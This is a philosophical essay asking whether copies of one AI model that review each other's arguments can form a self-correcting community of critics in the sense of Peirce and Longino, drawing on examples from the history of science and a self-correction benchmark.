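# Self-correction by a community of critics, and whether copies of one AI model can form one

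## What self-correction means and what a copy of an AI model is

Self-correction is the tendency of a method of inquiry to find and remove its own errors if people keep using it. Philosophers have long offered it as a reason to trust scientific method even though scientists are often wrong. The American philosopher Charles Peirce (1839–1914) gave the idea its best-known form and held that correction needs a community of inquirers. Helen Longino, a philosopher of science, later argued that the members of such a community must bring different assumptions to it. Both were writing about human beings, but developers now build AI systems in which many copies of one language model check each other's work. It is an open question whether such a group corrects itself in Peirce and Longino's sense or amounts to one inquirer consulted many times.

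To call a method self-correcting is to claim that its continued use will expose any wrong answers it gives now. Mayo (2005), in *Peircean Induction and the Error-Correcting Thesis*, takes this claim to be the basis of Peirce's account of scientific progress, in which knowledge grows because the methods of science correct errors. Bakalis (2010), in *Philosophical and historical dimensions of Charles S. Peirce's self-corrective thesis (SCT)*, describes the process as gradual, with inquirers modifying their hypotheses bit by bit and removing mistakes along the way. Laudan (1981), in *Peirce and the trivialization of the self-corrective thesis*, places the thesis in a nineteenth-century tradition of writing about method that began before Peirce. Change alone does not count as correction, because answers can keep changing without getting closer to the right one.

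Machine-learning researchers use "self-correction" in a narrower sense. In *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), for example, it means a model's ability to detect and revise errors in its own output. A model can be good at catching its own arithmetic mistakes and still belong to a line of inquiry in which no one ever discovers that the premise is false.

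### Resistance from the world and objections from people

An inquirer can learn of a mistake from a test or from another inquirer's objection. For example, an experiment may come out differently from the prediction, or a proof checker (a program that verifies every step of a formally written proof) may reject a step. An objection might point to a missing premise or to a case that the theory gets wrong. Objections depend on somebody thinking of them, whereas a failed prediction stays failed even if everyone in the laboratory has the same prejudice.

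In the sciences, criticism and evidence usually work together. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) recounts the long dispute over peptic ulcers, which some physicians blamed on excess stomach acid and others on bacteria. An influential 1954 study seemed to rule bacteria out, and research on them nearly stopped. A few dissenters continued, and in 1984 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren published evidence for a bacterial infection that eventually proved decisive. Dissent was needed to keep the research going after the 1954 study had misled the field, and new evidence was needed to settle the question. The example makes dissent look somewhat better than it is, because people rarely retell the cases in which a stubborn minority was wrong.

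Philosophers have to rely mostly on objections, because no instrument can measure whether parents owe more to their own children than to strangers, or whether a perfect duplicate of a person would be that person. They work with arguments, counterexamples and intuitions, which are judgments that seem true before anyone has argued for them. In *Claude’s Constitution*, a January 2026 document setting out the values it wants its model Claude to have, Anthropic calls metaethics and normative ethics unresolved, compares ethics to open empirical questions in physics, and wants Claude to take moral intuitions "seriously as data points". The comparison with physics is limited, because a physicist can check a doubtful reading by building a second instrument, and philosophers have no equivalent check on a doubtful intuition. They can explain it away, but whether the explanation succeeds is another philosophical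 question.

There are exceptions. A logician can show that a conclusion does not follow from its premises, and psychologists can refute a premise about how people make decisions. But anyone who finds the conclusion of a valid argument incredible can accept the logic and reject a premise. The dispute then moves to that premise, and often there is nothing to measure that would settle it.

This makes philosophy more vulnerable than chemistry to mistakes that all its critics share. An experiment may still reveal such a mistake to a chemist, but philosophers have little except other philosophers to correct them. It therefore matters a great deal who those philosophers are and how they formed their opinions.

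### How a language model is trained, and what its copies share

A language model is a program that takes text and computes the probability that each token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary comes next. To write, it picks a token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text, and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set during training.

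Training has two broad stages. In the first, pre-training, software feeds the model an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. The model picks up facts, styles of argument and popular misconceptions this way, since all of them help predict what people write. In the second stage, post-training, developers refine the model, for instance by training it on sample answers or by rewarding responses that raters prefer. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on the International AI Safety Report, developers increasingly use this stage to make models more capable.

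Post-training also shapes what the model favours. In a 2026 post on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic reported that demonstrations of good behaviour were often insufficient, and that teaching Claude to explain why some actions are better than others could work better. If so, the model learns a way of justifying behaviour along with the behaviour itself, and it probably uses that reasoning when asked to judge an argument.

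A copy is one running instance of a model. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, distinguish several meanings of "instance". The model itself is an abstract function defined by its architecture and weights. A physical instance is a piece of hardware running that function. A virtual instance is the model as it takes part in a single conversation, on whatever hardware. The virtual instance is the natural unit for counting critics, because a provider may send successive turns of one conversation to servers in different states, while a single chip handles many conversations at once. Ten copies are therefore ten conversations running on one set of weights. Beckmann and Butlin ask which of these entities, if any, is a mind, but the number of copies does not depend on the answer.

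All the copies have in common whatever training left in the weights. That includes what the model knows and the gaps in what it knows, its learned preferences among answers, and its background assumptions, the often unstated beliefs that connect evidence to a hypothesis and that Longino's account is chiefly about. Anthropic acknowledges that training may leave Claude with mistaken beliefs or flawed values without Claude being aware of it, and that errors can repeat across conversations. (Models from different developers learn from overlapping text and may have some of the same faults. How many is a matter for measurement.)

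Copies can differ in their prompts, their context and the random sampling of their output. The prompt is the instruction a copy receives. The context is everything in its conversation so far, including documents and its own earlier reasoning. Copies don't necessarily remember other conversations, so two of them may share only their weights.

Context has a large effect on a model's answers because of how the model processes text. For each token, it stores two lists of numbers: a key, which indexes what kind of information is there, and a value, which holds the information. At every later token, the model forms a third list, a query, compares it with all the stored keys, and draws in the values in proportion to how well their keys match. Beckmann and Butlin calculate that in Llama 3 70B, which they put at no more than a twentieth the size of the leading models, the prediction at the 101st token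 draws on 64,000 such links to earlier text (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, times 100 earlier positions). A copy that has just read a treatise on the evolution of altruism may therefore answer a question about family duties quite differently from one that has not, even though both have the same weights.

Singer and Garzino Demo think a group of copies of one model can gain the benefits of diversity if each copy is prompted to reason differently. They expect a copy told to reason as a neoclassical economist to attend to incentives and efficiency, and one told to reason as a political theorist to attend to power and precedent. Yet they also deny that a model can simulate a diverse team by playing devil's advocate against itself, because all its internal critics share the same priors and training data. These two claims are hard to reconcile, since a prompted economist has the same priors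 behind it as a devil's advocate does. The paper also reports no experiment to show how much a prompt changes a model's reasoning.

### Slips and blind spots

Sampling matters because some errors happen by chance. A setting called temperature controls how often the program picks a token other than the most probable one. At zero it always picks the most probable token, so ten copies with the same prompt and context would write practically the same review. At higher settings their reviews differ, and one copy may notice what another missed.

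Suppose a copy reading a flawed passage notices the flaw half the time. Its failures are slips, errors that a second attempt may avoid. If ten copies read the passage separately, the chance that all of them miss the flaw is 1/2 to the tenth power, or about one in a thousand. If a copy notices another flaw only one time in fifty, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82%. This second flaw is a blind spot, a kind of error that a critic misses almost every time, however often it looks. Sampling is equally random in both cases, but the weights and the prompt fix the chance of noticing each flaw before any copy begins to read, and that chance is much lower for the second flaw.

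Singer and Garzino Demo describe both ends of this scale. A copy stuck on a common misconception may escape it if another copy, run at high temperature, samples a less likely token. But if the training data has a systematic gap, such as one about some chemical interaction, the model's internal critics will generally share it, and asking again produces only "the most likely critique that a model of its type would generate." Most real errors presumably fall between these extremes. Because the prompt and context also affect the probabilities, a model may miss a flaw under one instruction but detect it easily under another.

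Tsui (2025) provides good evidence for that last point in *Self-Correction Bench*, though he uses the same term in a confusing way. He took questions with known answers and planted an identical error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. In his illustration, the model corrected a user who wrote that one plus one is three, but stopped without correcting the same error in its own answer. Tsui calls this gap the "blind spot" and computes it as one minus the ratio of the model's success rate on its own errors to its success rate on the user's. A model that corrects 80% of the errors in the user's message and 20% of those in its own reply would score 75%. The average across 14 open models was 64.5%. He set the temperature to zero, so chance in sampling does not explain the result.

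The models in that test had the knowledge but failed to use it. Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the gap by 89.3% on average. Tsui traces the failure to post-training, where the sample answers developers use contain almost no examples of a writer catching a mistake. The tested models do not reason at length before answering and are well behind the leading systems of late 2026, so the exact figures are probably out of date. The training data for models that reason at length contains far more such corrections.

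The finding is only partly encouraging for copies that review one another. A fresh copy receives the text as somebody else's work, so it should escape the handicap of authorship. But the finding comes from planted errors, which differ from those a model makes by itself. When Tsui collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as coming from outside, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. He points out that the missed errors are ambiguous, because some may require knowledge the model lacks. Those would be blind spots in the wider sense, and presenting the text as someone else's would not remove them.

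Copies can also exchange messages. In multi-agent debate, several model instances answer a question separately, read each other's reasoning and revise their answers over several rounds. The instances may all be copies of one model (a same-model panel) or come from different models (a mixed-model panel).

### Ten copies and one argument: an invented example

In this invented case, an AI system is working on the question of whether parents owe more to their own children than to strangers. At some point it has adopted the rule that it should discount an intuition if evolution explains it. It writes this argument.

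1. Most people have the intuition that parents owe more to their own children than to strangers.
2. Evolution explains this intuition, because ancestors who favoured their own offspring left more descendants.
3. By the rule, the intuition is therefore weak evidence.
4. Therefore parents do not owe more to their own children than to strangers.
5. Suffering is bad no matter who undergoes it, as anyone can see on reflection. So parents should spend their money wherever it prevents the most suffering.

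Step 4 contains a logical slip, because losing the evidence for a claim does not show that the claim is false. The system might well avoid this mistake if it wrote the argument again.

The other flaw is harder to point to because it is an omission. Step 5 also rests on an intuition that evolution can readily explain, since animals that minded being hurt avoided injury and lived longer. The system needs this intuition and never applies its rule to it, though it uses the rule to discount the intuition that conflicts with its argument. If the system applied the rule evenly, the argument might have no support left. A proof checker would reject step 4 once someone had written the argument out formally, but neither a proof checker nor an experiment would detect the uneven use of the rule.

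The system now opens ten fresh conversations with copies of itself, pastes in the argument and asks each copy to list its faults. This is a common arrangement. Anthropic describes one instance of Claude directing others as subagents, and wants the directing instance to treat what they send back as information to weigh, so the system would be free to ignore its reviewers. The ten copies get the same instruction, their outputs are sampled randomly as usual, and none sees another's report. All ten share the system's habit of sparing the intuitions it favors if that habit came from training, but they start without it if it came from something earlier in the system's own conversation. How many of the ten will find the mistake in step 4, and how many will notice that the rule only ever counts against one side?

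## Peirce on why correction needs a community

Peirce thought that people give up a belief when they come to doubt it, and that they cannot doubt it simply by deciding to. He saw meeting people who think differently as one cause of doubt. If he is right, the ten reviewers in the example can help only if they can raise doubt about something the system now assumes.

### Belief, surprise and doubt

In *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), Peirce describes a belief as a habit that settles how a person will act when the occasion arises. Habits also govern inference. Someone who sees a spinning copper disk stop between the poles of a magnet, and expects every copper disk to do the same, has a habit of treating one piece of copper as a guide to the rest. Peirce calls the formula for such a habit a guiding principle, and notes that this one would be much less safe for brass. People usually reason by guiding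 principles without stating them. The AI system in the example also follows one, which is to discount intuitions that evolution explains, except the ones it needs.

Doubt is an uneasy state that people struggle to escape, and Peirce calls this struggle inquiry. Suppose a physicist spins a disk that she takes to be copper, and it fails to stop. Surprised, she begins to doubt either her rule or the label on the disk. She tests the material, finds that it is painted plastic, and from then on checks what a disk is made of before predicting how it will behave. Her new belief is another habit, which will last until something surprises her again. She stops inquiring once she has it because, as Peirce writes, a firm belief satisfies people completely, "whether the belief be true or false".

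Descartes recommended that philosophers begin by doubting everything. Peirce, in *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities* (1868), called this self-deception. We start with all our prejudices, he wrote, and they "are things which it does not occur to us can be questioned." A philosopher who follows Descartes gives up her beliefs only in form, and will end up formally recovering them. In later passages that Hildebrand quotes in *Genuine Doubt and the Community in Peirce's Theory of Inquiry*, Peirce goes further, saying that genuine doubt always comes from outside, usually from surprise, and that nobody can surprise herself by an act of will. Telling a copy of an AI model to question all its assumptions looks a lot like Descartes's maxim. The copy will write down some doubts, but it may go on drawing the same inferences as before.

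Peirce also wanted inquirers to stay open to correction, which fits awkwardly with his ban on pretended doubt. Boyd, in *Levi's Challenge and Peirce's Theory/Practice Distinction*, discusses this tension, which Isaac Levi pointed out in 1980. Gregory (2022), in *Charles Peirce and the Community of Philosophical Inquiry*, quotes a passage that gives part of an answer. In it, Peirce says that a person can be perfectly certain of each of her beliefs and still think it likely that at least one is false. Someone else might be able to identify the false belief even though she cannot.

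### Four ways of settling an opinion

Peirce compares four methods of reaching a settled belief. The simplest is tenacity, which means picking an answer, repeating it and avoiding anything that might disturb it. A friend once begged him not to read a certain newspaper in case its fallacies changed his mind about free trade. Peirce does not call tenacity irrational, because the person who uses it never set out to be rational. He predicts that it will fail in practice because "the social impulse is against it." The believer meets people who think differently, and it occurs to him in some saner moment that their opinions are as good as his, which shakes his confidence even though nobody has refuted him.

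The mechanism works only if a person's neighbours disagree with him. In a village where everyone favours free trade, a tenacious free-trader would hear his neighbours repeat his own opinion and would probably hold it more firmly than he would alone.

Under what Peirce calls the method of authority, a state deliberately produces agreement by teaching one doctrine and silencing its opponents, by massacre if necessary. Peirce thinks this works much better than the method of tenacity, but no state can regulate every opinion. A few people notice that other countries and other centuries have held different beliefs. They realise that they hold their own views because of where they happened to grow up, and start to doubt them.

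A language model's opinions also depend on its training, but its copies cannot reveal this to one another by disagreeing, since they were all trained the same way. They are less isolated than hermits, though. Peirce's doubters could learn about foreign doctrines from books, and pre-training exposes a model to far more books than any person could read. But a model can describe a rival doctrine accurately without becoming less confident of its own.

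Peirce's third method, which he calls the a priori method, looks the most like philosophy. People converse, look at matters "in different lights", and gradually settle on what seems "agreeable to reason". Plato found it agreeable to reason that the distances between the celestial spheres should match the lengths of strings that sound harmonious chords, while Kepler derived them from the regular solids. Peirce respects this method more than the first two but says its failure has been the most obvious. It turns inquiry into something like the development of taste, and metaphysicians have swung between material and spiritual systems since antiquity without agreeing.

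This result suggests that discussion is not enough, because the a priori method already includes discussion among people who differ. Peirce explains that such a process removes the effects of some accidents and "only magnifies that of others." Copies of one AI model that compare their reports might likewise cancel out the accidents of sampling while growing more confident in whatever preferences they all acquired in training.

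The fourth method is science, which lets beliefs depend on "some external permanency", something our thinking cannot change and that can affect everyone. It is the only one of the four methods that a person can follow wrongly by its own standard. Under the method of tenacity, anything a person does to protect his belief is correct, but a chemist can run an experiment badly, and further experiments can show that she did.

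Philosophers can run few experiments, but in 1868 Peirce advised them to imitate the sciences by starting from premises that others can scrutinise and by trusting many varied arguments over any single one. He said their reasoning should resemble a cable of many slender fibres, not a chain, which is only as strong as its weakest link. This is good advice as long as the arguments would not all fail for the same reason. Ten arguments against special duties to one's children give little more support than one if they all rest on the intuition that suffering is equally bad everywhere.

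### Why one inquirer is not enough

Peirce wrote in 1868 that "we individually cannot reasonably hope to attain the ultimate philosophy which we pursue", and concluded that we can seek it only for the community of philosophers. He was objecting to Descartes's rule that whatever one is clearly convinced of is true, which makes each person the judge of whether her own beliefs are true. He says that metaphysicians who follow this rule all agree that metaphysics is more certain than physics, but agree about nothing else. In the sciences, a theory is treated as provisional until competent people accept it. If "disciplined and candid minds" examine a theory carefully and reject it, its author ought to doubt it.

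Peirce's definition of reality gives a deeper reason why correction needs a community. He defines the real as what information and reasoning would finally lead to, so it does not depend on "the vagaries of me and you." No individual lives long enough to finish that process, but a philosopher can contribute a theory, a refutation or an instructive failure, and the community continues from there. The community has no fixed boundary and can keep adding to its knowledge.

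Peirce's *The Doctrine of Chances* (1878) defines the probability of a kind of inference as the proportion of cases, in the long run, in which it leads to the truth. Peirce then imagines a man who must draw one card. A red card will bring him eternal happiness, and a black one eternal misery. He can draw from a pack of twenty-five red cards and one black, or from a pack of twenty-five black cards and one red. He should obviously choose the mostly red pack. But he will draw only once, so there is no long run for him, and the good odds will be no comfort if he draws the black card. A lifetime of inferences is also finite. Peirce concludes that the man reasons logically only if he cares how such choices turn out for everyone in an unlimited community who might face them.

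Most people will think that the man has an excellent selfish reason to choose the red pack. The argument relies on Peirce's view that probability has no meaning for a single case, which many would reject. It also requires less of the community than the argument from tenacity does. A thousand copies of one man drawing cards would provide a long run just as well as a thousand strangers, whereas the tenacious believer has to meet people unlike himself. The argument does not exclude machines as such, since the community must extend to "all races of beings" with whom we can enter into intellectual relation.

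### Three jobs for a community

Peirce wrote scattered remarks about community over several decades but never used the phrase "community of inquiry". Matthew Lipman and Ann Margaret Sharp coined it in 1978 for their work on teaching philosophy to children. Gregory reconstructs three roles that a community plays in Peirce's theory: shared interpretation of signs, corroboration and mutual criticism.

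Inquirers need a common stock of words and concepts before they can compare their claims. Supplying it is a role that Gregory calls semiosis, and it mainly requires that the community's members be alike. Copies of one model should do this very well, since they attach the same associations to the same words. But Peirce thought every sign vague and in need of further interpretation, and copies will tend to interpret a vague word in the same way without noticing that it is vague. For example, "Parents owe more to their own children" may mean that parents must do more for them, or that a child's claim outweighs a stranger's when the two conflict. Two people who read it differently would soon misunderstand each other and discover the ambiguity.

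Corroboration requires several inquirers to reach a finding independently, in varied circumstances and with as little collaboration as possible. One person's eyesight, memory and arithmetic can all fail, and Gregory notes that for Peirce even repeated observations by the same observer never suffice. In 1878 Peirce gave the example of two rules for answering yes-or-no questions, one right 81% of the time and the other 93%, whose errors are unrelated. When they agree, the odds that they are right are 81/19 times 93/7, or about 57 to 1. If the second rule were just the first applied again, their agreement would leave the odds at 81 to 19. Corroboration therefore needs many inquirers whose mistakes have different causes, though they need not disagree about anything important.

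Criticism needs close collaboration, since a critic has to follow an argument in detail to find fault with it. Gregory lists pride, self-interest, group loyalty and ideology among the causes of human error, and says that the factors that make us fallible also make our errors harder for us to see than other people's. A fresh copy has no pride of authorship to protect. But loyalties and ideologies belong to whole groups, and a critic who has the same ideology as the author will miss the same things. For such errors one critic who thinks differently may be worth more than a hundred who do not. (Longino later turned this into an explicit requirement.)

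Members of a group can corroborate one another's conclusions only if they reach them separately, so they cannot do this while discussing and criticizing those conclusions. They can record independent verdicts first and argue afterwards, as the model instances in multi-agent debate do.

According to Peirce, experience shows that calm and careful consideration of the same premises, "including prejudices", leads everyone to the same judgment. He means this as reassurance that reasoning is reliable. If it is true, critics with identical premises and prejudices need one another's criticism only when one of them has been careless.

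### Does induction correct itself?

Even a well-chosen community will make progress only if its methods expose errors. Peirce claimed that induction does this. He wrote that an induction's conclusion may be wrong at any stage, but "the further application of the same method must correct the error". Mayo takes this passage as the statement of the self-correcting thesis. The easiest case is an estimate, such as how often the letter *e* occurs in an English book. The first page may give a misleading figure, but further counting corrects it, and the figure changes less and less as the count grows.

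Laudan objects that Peirce shows correction only in cases like estimating how often a letter occurs, and so trivialises a thesis that was supposed to cover the methods of science in general. Counting more letters in a book will improve the estimate for *e*, but it will not show that the book was a poor sample of English, that letter frequency was the wrong thing to study, or that a theory about why *e* is common is false. Laudan also distinguishes the strong claim that scientists have a technique for finding a better theory once they have refuted one from the weaker claim that they can tell whether a proposed alternative is closer to the truth.

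Mayo replies that counting letters and testing theories differ only in degree, because both can be severe tests. A hypothesis passes a severe test if the data agree with it and the test would very probably have given a less favourable result had the hypothesis been false. She reads Peirce's kinds of induction as a scale of severity. The least severe is what he called the "pooh-pooh argument", which accepts a claim merely because no one has evidence against it. Tests of a hypothesis by its predictions are more severe, especially when the predictions are of a new kind. Statistical tests are the most severe, and they let inquirers calculate how surprising a result would be if the hypothesis were false.

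Her example is hormone replacement therapy. Researchers randomly assign half of a group of women to the therapy and compare cancer rates. They calculate the chance of an even larger difference arising if the therapy added no risk. A very small chance is evidence that the therapy does add risk. If the result was a fluke, researchers who repeat the trial will rarely get such a large difference, so they will discover the error.

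The reply answers the charge that only estimates get corrected, since a repeated trial can overturn a hypothesis about the cause of a disease. It does less to answer the strong claim that Laudan distinguished. In a passage that Hildebrand quotes, Peirce conceded that experiments can show us "when we have surmised wrong", but that the right surmise "is left for us to produce." People with varied training will probably produce more candidate hypotheses.

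Severity also helps in reading a set of reviews. Suppose all ten copies approve the argument about parents. Their approval is good evidence against the kind of error that each copy catches about half the time. It is little better than the pooh-pooh argument as evidence against an error in the copies' blind spot, and the uneven use of the rule may be such an error. The ten reports look the same in both cases, so a reader has to know the copies' detection rates. There is no agreed answer key for measuring those rates on philosophical errors.

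A copy's confidence cannot replace these rates. In a passage that Mayo quotes, Peirce complained that subjective probabilities "express nothing but the conformity of a new suggestion to our prepossessions". That is too harsh about subjective probability in general, but it does describe ten copies that rate an argument as plausible because it matches what they learned in training.

### A dialogue with a later self

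At the end of the 1868 paper, Peirce makes the distinction between the individual and the community less clear. He says that a thought is what it is only by "addressing a future thought", which is identical to it in value as thought but more developed. Someone who thinks a problem through is therefore in a kind of dialogue with her later self, who will take up the argument and perhaps reject it.

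If even solitary thinking has the form of a conversation, an exchange between ten virtual instances of one model surely does too, and so it can look like a community. Each instance has its own context and can refuse what another tells it. Their lack of separate bodies would hardly matter to Peirce, who calls the organism "only an instrument of thought" and says that a man's language is the sum total of the man.

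The same passage also supports the opposite reading, that an exchange between copies may be one mind's reflection spread over several context windows. A copy that receives another copy's argument and develops it fits Peirce's description of the later thought almost exactly. Peirce adds that an individual's separate existence shows itself only in "ignorance and error". On this view, two people are separate inquirers because each is ignorant or mistaken where the other is not. Copies with the same prompt and context have the same information and tend to make the same mistakes, so by this measure they are barely separate. A copy given a document that the others have not seen is somewhat more separate.

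The second reading seems better for the ten reviewers, who differ only through sampling. Their work still has some value. In the 1877 printing of *The Fixation of Belief*, Peirce wrote that thinking about a matter once doubt has ceased would have no purpose. A later text of the essay adds an exception for self-criticism, so Peirce evidently came to see some point in re-examining settled beliefs. People often find mistakes in their own drafts. Gregory agrees, but thinks a community is incomparably better at finding them.

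### Can inquirers with the same habits surprise each other?

Copies of one AI model can form a community of critics if they have had different experiences. If the physicist with the plastic disk had a twin with the same training and opinions, her report would surprise him as much as the disk surprised her. Likewise, a copy that has searched a database may tell the others something none of them expected. The surprise comes from the disk or the database and reaches the others through conversation.

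Copies can also surprise each other without new evidence, because nobody works out all the consequences of their beliefs. Suppose one of the ten copies applies the system's rule to every intuition in the argument and finds that it counts against the one about suffering too. When it tells a second copy that accepts both the rule and that intuition, the second copy discovers that two of its beliefs conflict. Peirce allowed that the novel experience that breaks a belief may be "external or internal", and this would be an internal one. Hildebrand argues that reflection can bring out doubts already implied by a person's experience but cannot create new ones. He reasons that if inquirers could create doubts, they might do so to protect pet theories, and their opinions would then drift apart. That would be a bad result, but this hardly shows that reflection can't create doubts. Even if he is right,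 copies could lead one another to doubt a belief that conflicts with others they hold.

But habits also govern which consequences anyone works out. If training gave the system its tendency to leave congenial intuitions unchallenged, most of the copies will share it, and a copy that objects has to persuade nine others with the same tendency. They may reply that suffering is obviously a special case. Still, they cannot easily dismiss the dissenter as ignorant or badly trained, since it has the same knowledge and training. Experiments are needed to find out how models actually respond to a dissenting copy.

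Some assumptions conflict with nothing else the inquirers believe. People who had only ever handled copper might assume that all metals behave like copper, and discussion among them would not reveal the mistake. Sooner or later someone would spin a brass disk and see that it behaves differently. Ethics may have no comparable test. Someone who starts from different intuitions can at least raise the question, although Peirce's history of metaphysics suggests that the two sides might then argue indefinitely.

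Copies also have trouble with the last step of Peirce's cycle, in which inquiry ends in a new habit. A person who loses an argument may reason differently the next day. When a copy changes its answer during a conversation, its weights don't change, so a new copy starts with the old habit. For the correction to last, the system must save the conclusion where later copies will read it, or the developer must train the model on it.

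## Longino on criticism that exposes shared assumptions

Peirce thought people begin to doubt their beliefs when they meet others who think differently, but he said little about which differences matter. Helen Longino gave a more specific answer in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) and *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002). Scientists interpret data using assumptions they often do not notice, and the person most likely to notice an assumption is someone who does not make it. She therefore judges how objective a community is partly by whether such people can get a hearing and change what the others believe.

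### How evidence depends on assumptions

Longino's argument starts from a gap between what scientists observe and what they conclude. In a 1996 restatement, *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, she points out that data may consist of correlations while the hypothesis is about causes. Likewise, a physicist records signals in a detector and draws conclusions about particles nobody can see. Logic alone doesn't get the physicist from the signals to the particles without a background assumption, such as a theory of how particles set off the detector.

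*Feminism and Philosophy of Science* (Potter, 2006) gives an example of how easily an assumption of this kind is overlooked. In 1973 Robert Lehrke tried to explain why institutions for people whom doctors then called mentally retarded held more males than females. He proposed that several genes for intelligence lie on the X chromosome, so that men's intelligence varies more than women's around the same average. More men than women would then have very low intelligence. More would also have very high intelligence, which supposedly explained why men did better in education and earned more. But the sex ratio in institutions is evidence about intelligence only if families and doctors sent both sexes there on the same terms. If families kept daughters at home more often than sons, the institutions would hold more males even if the two sexes varied equally in intelligence.

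An example with invented probabilities illustrates this dependence. Let H be the hypothesis that men's intelligence varies more than women's, and E the surplus of males in institutions. Someone who assumes that institutions admitted both sexes on the same terms might put the probability of E at 90% if H is true and 20% if H is false. E is then 4.5 times as likely if H is true, which is considerable support for H. Someone who assumes that families kept their daughters at home might put the two probabilities at 95% and 90%. The ratio is then about 1.06, so E barely supports H. These two people agree about the records and the mathematics but disagree about a background assumption, and nobody can say how strongly E supports H without specifying one.

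Longino calls her view contextual empiricism. It is empiricist because observations and experiments remain the best grounds for accepting or rejecting a theory, and contextual because what they support depends on the assumptions people bring to them. Longino argues that other scientists can stop someone from choosing whatever assumptions lead to the conclusion they want. A colleague with a different point of view may challenge an assumption, and whoever relies on it then has to defend it, find evidence for it or give it up. Lehrke's critics, for instance, could have asked for admission records.

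This safeguard works only if somebody raises the question. When everyone in a field makes the same assumption, nobody has reason to state it, and a hypothesis that relies on it looks like a plain report of the data. Longino wants criticism to ensure that no assumptions prevail merely because of their "commonality or invisibility".

Okruhlik (1994), in *Gender and the Biological Sciences*, argues that careful testing may not expose a false assumption, because scientists can compare a hypothesis only with rivals that somebody has proposed. If men in a sexist culture have proposed all the theories of female behaviour, then even scientists with a perfect method of choosing between theories will choose the best of the sexist ones. That theory will look better confirmed with every test it passes.

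A failed prediction does not necessarily expose a shared assumption, because scientists have to decide which part of the theory to blame. Okruhlik's example, taken from the biologist Anne Fausto-Sterling, is the nineteenth-century effort to explain women's supposedly lower intelligence by measuring skulls. The craniometers first proposed that larger brains are more intelligent, but this implied that elephants are more intelligent than people. The ratio of brain to body favoured women, so they quickly dropped it. The ratio of facial bones to cranial bones gave the wrong result for birds. They next pointed to men's larger frontal lobes, until newer research located the intellect in the parietal lobes, which they had thought were larger in women. They then re-evaluated the data and concluded that women's parietal lobes were smaller after all. The craniometers responded to each problem, but they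 never considered that women might be as intelligent as men.

Assumptions also affect which observations scientists follow up. Biologists long described the egg as passively waiting for an active sperm to burrow into it. Photographs of sea urchin fertilisation published in 1895 showed small projections on the egg's surface extending towards the sperm, but according to Okruhlik, researchers largely ignored this evidence until some began to describe the egg as an active partner. She adds that the newer account was still controversial when she wrote.

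### Two readings of the same stone tools

In a 1983 article, which Okruhlik summarises, Longino and the biologist Ruth Doell examined a dispute about human evolution. Anthropologists disagreed about how to interpret stone tools made by early humans.

According to the "man the hunter" account, tool use developed from male hunting. Its background assumption came from evolutionary biology. Darwin had written that men had to defend their families and hunt for food, which required observation, reason and invention, and that natural selection had therefore improved these faculties in men. An anthropologist who accepts this will probably see a chipped stone as a weapon or a butchering tool, and will treat a site full of them as evidence that hunting made our ancestors intelligent.

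The "woman the gatherer" account begins with the extra food that females needed during pregnancy and while feeding their young. Its supporters think females invented tools for digging, carrying and preparing food, and for defending themselves against predators as they gathered. The first tools would have been sticks and reeds, and tool use would be much older than the hunting account implies. On this account, the stones were a late addition, and people may have used some of them to cut roots instead of meat.

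The two accounts also differ over what the lack of earlier tools shows. If the first tools were stone, the oldest stone tools show roughly when tool use began. If they were sticks, they have probably rotted, so the lack of earlier tools is no evidence against the gathering account. This also makes that account harder to test. Some research suggested that female gatherers provided up to 80% of the diet in societies that anthropologists used to call hunter-gatherers. The figure counts against the idea that people lived mainly on what men hunted, but it comes from recent societies, so applying it to early humans requires another assumption.

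Okruhlik thinks the gathering account can be useful even if it is false. It made clear that archaeologists had assumed the link between stone tools and hunting, which could previously have been mistaken for a discovery.

Both accounts, however, assume that men hunted and women gathered. Each side needed this assumption, so neither had any reason to challenge the other about it. Anthropologists have since argued over how strictly early humans divided their work by sex. Although the gathering theorists exposed an assumption they did not make themselves, they were no better placed than their opponents to notice this one, which both sides shared.

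The invented argument about parents and children depends on an assumption in the same way. Someone who believes that people come to recognise their obligations through natural attachments could accept the evolutionary explanation and see no reason to discount the intuition. She and the AI system might never settle the matter, but they could at least discover that they disagree about that assumption.

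### Four conditions for transformative criticism

Longino thinks some exchanges of opinion are not useful, since a discussion may just spread one person's preferences to everyone else. She sets out four norms for transformative criticism, which is criticism that can change a community's beliefs, methods or assumptions.

A community must have publicly recognised venues, usually journals and conferences, where people can criticise evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning. Lee and Schunn (2011), in *Social Biases and Solutions for Procedural Objectivity*, quote Longino's view that peer review should bring another point of view to bear on the subject, as well as check the data and the reasoning. They also surveyed editors of general philosophy journals. Of the seventeen who replied, about 63% said that they sometimes decided on the basis of a single review, and only half said that they gave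 any consideration to choosing a reviewer who disagreed with the author. An author whose only reviewer belongs to the same school of thought may have met no other point of view, even though the paper went through a public venue.

Uptake is the requirement that a community respond to criticism. Longino says the community must do more than tolerate dissent, and its beliefs must change over time in response to the discussion. A community that answers an objection has responded to it, even if it keeps its original view. Uptake can fail even in a community that changes its mind often. The craniometers revised their theory whenever a measurement went against them, but every revision protected the same belief.

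The community must also have public standards for evaluating theories and criticisms. According to Longino, these standards oblige members to attend to criticism that is relevant to the community's aims and let them ignore the rest. The standards are open to criticism too, but anyone criticising one of them has to hold others fixed while doing so.

A standard for judging theories fails when it protects the assumption that critics need to question. Thomas Kuhn's list of the virtues of a good theory includes consistency with accepted theories in other fields. The hunting theorists borrowed their picture of male-driven evolution from biology, so their account had this virtue. An account that gave women the leading part would lack it only because biologists made the same assumption as the anthropologists. Longino observes that some feminist writers on science value novelty instead, because they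 suspect any framework that scientists developed while women were largely excluded. She argues that neither Kuhn's virtues nor the feminist alternatives are a reliable guide to the truth in every context, and she does not claim that novel theories are more likely to be true.

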